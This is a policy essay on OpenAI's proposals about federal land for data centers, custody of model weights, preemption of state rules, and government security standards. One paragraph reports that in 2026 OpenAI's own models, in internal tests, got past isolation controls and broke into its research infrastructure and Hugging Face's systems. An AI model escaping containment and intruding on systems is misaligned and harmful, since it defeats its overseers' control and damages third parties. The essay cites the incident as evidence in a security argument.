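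None of the announcements from the Energy Department, OpenAI or Nvidia includes security terms, such as a standard for guarding model weights, rules on who may enter, or a role for government inspectors. The leases may contain terms that the parties prefer not to publicize, and OpenAI can apply its own controls to its software. But the public cannot tell whether anyone has accepted the security duties in Biden's order.

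The project as announced would not have met the power terms of Biden's order, which counted a gas plant as clean only if it captured at least 90 percent of its carbon dioxide. The announcements don't mention carbon capture. The order would also have required SB Energy to report the project's investors, including its Japanese parent company, to the government.

### The letter and the deal

The table compares the main requests in Park's letter with the terms announced for Ohio.

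| OpenAI's request, May 2025 | Ohio campus, 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 300 buildable acres | A 3,475-acre federal site, 1,200 of it occupied by the old plant, plus just over 1,000 private acres |
| Industrial-scale water | Access to the site's water system; recirculating cooling should keep ongoing use low |
| Highways, rail and ports | 12 miles of rail line on the site, a US highway and two rivers nearby |
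| Skilled labor and local support | An agreement with building unions; $80 million in community funds from OpenAI and SB Energy |
| Power soon | 0.8 GW in 2028, largely through existing grid equipment; the rest needs new plants and lines |
| Fast permits | Permits and environmental reviews still needed |
| Simple leases | OpenAI deals with SB Energy, which deals with the government |
| Federal loans and guarantees | None announced for the campus; Nvidia and Japanese funding instead |

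OpenAI got the land and the simple lease it wanted, but the case that federal land speeds up construction is weaker. Its first capacity will arrive after the end-of-2027 target that both Biden and Trump's Energy Department had set. The department describes Portsmouth as designed for 2.2 GW, less than a quarter of the power now planned, so most of the campus must wait for new construction. If the first buildings go up on private land, the federal lease will have done little to speed them up. The site's existing grid connections could still be an advantage for the first phase.

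### Cleanup, consent and public return

The Energy Department has been cleaning up radioactive and other contamination at Portsmouth since 1989, and the United States has spent billions of dollars on it, according to Reuters' *Japan’s SoftBank and AEP strike public-private deal for Ohio natural gas power* (2026). SB Energy has promised to pay for faster cleanup, and OpenAI describes the federal part of the campus as remediated land. The promise could save public money, but the announcements give no amount and don't specify who would pay if builders found more contamination. A developer in a hurry has reason to want the land released quickly, so the cleanup standard matters as much as who pays.

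Local people have a limited say. Under the department's 2025 request, redevelopment requires input from the Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative, a local organization, but not its approval. OpenAI signed its lease before agreeing on an Ohio Community Compact with residents. It has promised to let local priorities shape the compact and to publish yearly figures on hiring, water and energy. Residents can therefore influence how the company spends its community money, but the compact gives them no vote on whether the campus goes ahead.

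The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, opposes the whole policy. It argues in *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land* that the AI boom has shown no clear public benefit to justify turning over public land to technology firms. Federal officials answer that the Ohio project will bring jobs, lower electricity prices and a stronger grid. SB Energy is to pay $4.2 billion for transmission lines, make spare power available to other customers, and cut its use or supply backup power in emergencies. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) adds that the data center "could have dedicated support" for research on fusion, quantum computing and national security.

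AI Now's call to protect federal land has less force at an old uranium plant than on undeveloped land. Its point about public benefit is harder to answer because the department has not announced the rent. The department said in 2025 that it might count in-kind contributions toward a developer's costs, so the cleanup may replace some of the rent. Without figures for the rent and the cleanup, outsiders can't judge whether the price is fair. The research support is only a possibility, whereas Biden's order would have required companies to offer the government access to their models and to pay for decommissioning their data centers. The Ohio announcements don't assign the decommissioning cost to anyone, and Nvidia's guarantee would compensate SB Energy, not the government, if the project failed.

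## Who should hold and protect the model weights?

OpenAI generally proposes to keep its own weights and have the government help guard them. It makes an exception for classified work, where a government laboratory may hold a copy. Until 2026 OpenAI wanted this cooperation to be voluntary, and it asked for relief from state laws in return.

### Help from the government

In the Economic Blueprint, OpenAI asked federal agencies to share security information that the government "alone maintains", including briefings on threats to the industry and advice on stopping industrial spies. An intelligence agency that monitors foreign hackers may learn of their plans before a company could detect them in its own network. In March 2025 Lehane asked specifically for classified threat intelligence and for tools to act on it.

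OpenAI also wanted secure places to test its models. The blueprint mentions classified computing clusters, and Lehane proposed test facilities at federal agencies. Some tests require secret knowledge. For example, a tester has to know how to build a nuclear weapon to judge whether a model's advice on building one is correct. Classified clusters normally aren't connected to the public internet, so a developer would probably have to install a copy of its model there. OpenAI doesn't specify who would control the copy or delete it afterwards.

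Lehane's last request was for faster facility clearances, which allow a company to do classified work. He wrote that getting one can take a year or longer. An agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, senior managers need personal clearances, and the company must show that foreign owners can't influence its classified work. But a clearance protects the government's secrets, and would not oblige OpenAI to guard the weights of its commercial models to the same standard.

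### Partnership in exchange for preemption

The Economic Blueprint describes a "defined, voluntary pathway" for companies that develop large language models. These companies would help the government design tests, let it test their models, and exchange information with it. In return, federal law would preempt, or override, state rules on the risks that national security agencies were handling.

In March 2025 Lehane proposed that the Commerce Department run the partnership as a single "front door" to the federal government, perhaps by remaking the AI Safety Institute. Companies that joined would get an easier route to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and protection from some legal liability. They would also be exempt from state rules on "frontier model security". His example was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. The bill would have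 required developers of the largest models to protect them against theft, so the state rules Lehane wanted to override included requirements to guard model weights.

By October 2025 the institute had become CAISI, and Lehane asked the White House to make it the government's main point of contact for AI companies. Under his proposal, CAISI would get more staff, evaluate models, use intelligence in its assessments and coordinate other agencies. Technical data that companies gave it voluntarily would be exempt from public records requests. Lehane also widened the request to preempt state rules on frontier model security so that it covered security "and safety".

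There is a good argument for putting one federal body in charge. State regulators can't see most classified intelligence, and a developer that has to satisfy many different security rules may spend more effort on paperwork than on protection. Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also supported preemption, according to Just Security's comparison of the March 2025 submissions. Anthropic and others wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute and give it a firmer legal basis.

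The bargain's weakness is that OpenAI named no minimum standard for companies to meet. If CAISI had told a developer that its weights were poorly protected, the developer could have ignored the advice and, as far as Lehane's proposals specify, kept its exemption from state law.

### Stricter rules for allies

Lehane was more willing to accept requirements abroad. His March submission discusses the AI diffusion rule, a Biden administration export rule that sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could obtain advanced American chips. He wanted to keep the tiers and admit more countries to the top one, which would include US allies.

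He suggested that security requirements for data centers in those top-tier countries could include a ban on Chinese equipment, ownership by companies based in top-tier countries, and "model weight security, and personnel security controls" that governments would keep up to date. In the same document, he described the domestic partnership as "purely voluntary and optional", so a copy of an OpenAI model in Norway might have come under binding rules that didn't apply to the same model in Texas.

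Some of the difference is reasonable. Export licenses already let the US government set conditions abroad, where American police and counterintelligence officers have less reach. Lehane also hoped that top-tier governments would coordinate their controls, which might have led the United States to adopt similar ones. But weights stolen in Texas are as useful to a thief as weights stolen in Norway, and most of OpenAI's largest planned sites were in the United States. OpenAI also left weight security out of the site criteria it sent to the Energy Department that May.

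The proposal soon lost its legal context. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule, and the security requirements in Biden's order on federal land ended two months later.

### From voluntary to mandatory

OpenAI changed its position in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, which asked Congress to require frontier developers to protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders. Developers would also have to hire outside auditors every year and report serious incidents, including unauthorized access to sensitive weights. Lehane had asked for liability protections in 2025, but the new blueprint opposed "blanket safe harbors".

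The weight-security rule is one sentence long and sets no standard for which attackers a company must be able to stop. OpenAI also limits the reporting rule to incidents "involving deployed models". Read literally, the rule would not require a developer to report the theft of a model that it had finished training but not yet deployed, which could be its most valuable. The blueprint partly makes up for these gaps with periodic technical assessments, in which organizations certified by CAISI would examine the security of frontier models.

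Under the blueprint, once CAISI had enough experts, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the blueprint, contrasts this with a proposal Anthropic published eight days after OpenAI's, which would let government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed testing.

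OpenAI still wants federal law to preempt state rules, but now as part of a mandatory national system covering every frontier developer. This addresses the objection that a company could trade a binding state rule for a voluntary federal one. Weights could still end up less safe if Congress adopted a weak security standard and barred states from setting a stronger one.

Preemption remains a proposal. Lehane acknowledged in March 2025 that it would take an act of Congress, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. *OpenAI offers a new policy blueprint*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong,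 noted that the draft had already started a dispute over preemption.

*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) called the draft "a productive step forward" and argued that states should not have to manage major national security risks. Congress had not acted by September 9, when *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) asked it to pass mandatory rules before adjourning. Until it does, Lehane wrote, OpenAI will support state laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. OpenAI hopes similar state laws will become the model for a federal one, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

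Stanciuc (2026) observed in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Lehane's list does suit a large company that already has security teams and outside testers, but Lehane would limit the duties to the few frontier laboratories, so they would not fall on small competitors.

### When the government holds a copy

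Lehane's March 2025 submission contains one clear exception to company custody. He proposed that OpenAI and other developers build custom models for national security, trained on classified data for jobs such as analyzing satellite images or classified nuclear work. This would "likely require on-premises deployment of model weights", meaning that the weights would be stored on computers at a government site. Models can reproduce parts of their training data, so these weights might contain secrets, which would give the government a reason to control them that it doesn't have with an ordinary commercial model.

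OpenAI had already agreed to something similar at Los Alamos. In January 2025 it announced that, with Microsoft, it would install one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Scientists at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would be able to use it. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. The laboratory controls the machine and decides who can log in, while OpenAI still owns the model. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether OpenAI can take the copy back or see how scientists use it.

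"Classified Stargate", which Lehane proposed in October 2025, would do this on a much larger scale. He wrote that the government was running short of AI chips in its classified clouds. Private investors, working with "government partners", would pay for data centers built for defense and intelligence agencies. The sites would need government accreditation, but Lehane didn't say which agency would grant it, or who would own the buildings, operate the computers and hold the weights. He listed the government's ability to work "outside of hyperscaler constraints" as one advantage. The plan would therefore also reduce the government's dependence on cloud companies that compete with OpenAI.

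No agency appears to have adopted Classified Stargate under that name. In May 2026, Lehane was still asking Congress for a standing supply of compute for national security, and the June blueprint included a request for classified compute for CAISI. These requests suggest that the shortage continued.

Before Lehane made his proposal, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended new technical standards for high-security data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. It also told agencies to make more use of classified computing. These recommendations concern military and intelligence work. For commercial models, the plan recommended that agencies help developers protect their technology, but it did not require them to meet a standard.

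In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Defense Department's classified networks, keeping more control than it had at Los Alamos. OpenAI said the models would run only in the cloud, that it would operate its own safety systems around them, and that its own security-cleared staff would stay involved. The department would not receive copies to install on drones or other equipment in the field. The weights still have to sit on servers approved for classified data, which may be outside OpenAI's own buildings.

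| Arrangement | Where the weights sit | Who controls them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's commercial models | Data centers that OpenAI or its partners run | OpenAI, with partners controlling some of the buildings |
| Los Alamos, since 2025 | The laboratory's supercomputer | The laboratory controls the machine; OpenAI owns the model |
| Custom national security models (proposed) | A government site | Unspecified; probably the agency |
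| Classified Stargate (proposed) | Privately financed, accredited data centers | Unspecified |
| Defense networks, 2026 | Classified cloud servers | OpenAI runs the safety systems; the department controls access to its network |

OpenAI has therefore accepted government custody of its model weights when the government is the customer, but it has not proposed that the government hold or guard the weights of models it provides to other customers.

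### Can a company stop a determined state?

The best-known scale for measuring this kind of protection comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers making opportunistic or low-priority attempts.
- Level 3: major criminal groups and insiders.
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable states.
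- Level 5: those states' top-priority operations, which might involve 1,000 people and a budget of $1 billion.

For level 5, RAND recommends keeping weights on completely isolated networks and limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. The speed limit works because the weight files are so large. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about three months to leave, while text answers could still get through. RAND judged that level 5 was not yet achievable, and that reaching it would take years of development and probably help from the national security agencies.

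Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI laboratories had nowhere near the security needed to keep out China, and that only the government had the experience and facilities to provide it. He wanted data centers to be cut off from outside networks and physically protected like military bases, and everyone who worked on the models to be strictly vetted. He expected the government to take charge of the most advanced AI development by 2027 or 2028.

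OpenAI's requests support part of this argument. OpenAI asks for classified intelligence because only the government has it, so it can't consistently claim that it could stop a foreign state alone. But needing the government's help doesn't mean needing the government to run the site. Agencies could warn developers, vet their staff and test their defenses, and Congress could make a security level mandatory, while the company kept the weights.

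In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI wrote that more than one person must approve access to the storage that holds research weights, that its research systems can send data only to approved internet addresses, and that internal and outside teams attack its defenses to find weaknesses. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) added that the company was separating sensitive systems more strictly, limiting staff to the information they need, and watching for unusual behavior by insiders. These measures are sensible, but the 2026 plan contains no test results and does not claim any particular level of protection.

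In 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, its own models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, cites the incident as a reason for stronger industry-wide standards. It wasn't a theft of weights by a foreign state, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI can protect its weights, because it shows that the company's internal barriers could fail against a capable attacker already inside them.

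Government control would have serious drawbacks of its own. Clearance rules would exclude many foreign researchers, and official approvals are slow. Lehane complained in 2025 that cloud services needed 12 to 18 months to win federal security approval, compared with one to three months under commercial practice. Similar delays in ordinary model development could erase the US lead that the security was meant to protect. Government custody would not rule out theft, either. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA).

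A government that held the only copies of the most powerful models could also use them against its own citizens. OpenAI's Economic Blueprint lists preventing this as a principle of democratic AI. Leaving the weights with a few companies concentrates power too, but courts and legislators can restrain a company more easily than a secret government program. A mandatory standard with independent inspection seems a better first step than a government takeover. The standard would need to be much more specific than the sentence in OpenAI's June blueprint.

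### The requests of late 2026

OpenAI's most recent safety proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, is mainly about limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers be required to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, and OpenAI left open how a developer would pass it. Weight security could count among the safeguards, but the summary doesn't list it. OpenAI's clearest request for a binding rule on weights is still the one from June.

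Days later, according to an early December report in the New York Times, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to voluntarily pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

The companies had partly cooperated. In a joint statement on December 5, they said they had told the government about the weaknesses before announcing them, had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods. They did not announce a pause, though they may have agreed to one privately. They were free to refuse one under a voluntary arrangement.

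The request was about research, and nothing in the statement suggests that anyone had tried to steal the models. But a foreign intelligence service that obtained the models' weights might be able to find the same weaknesses, even if the companies carefully guarded their written results.
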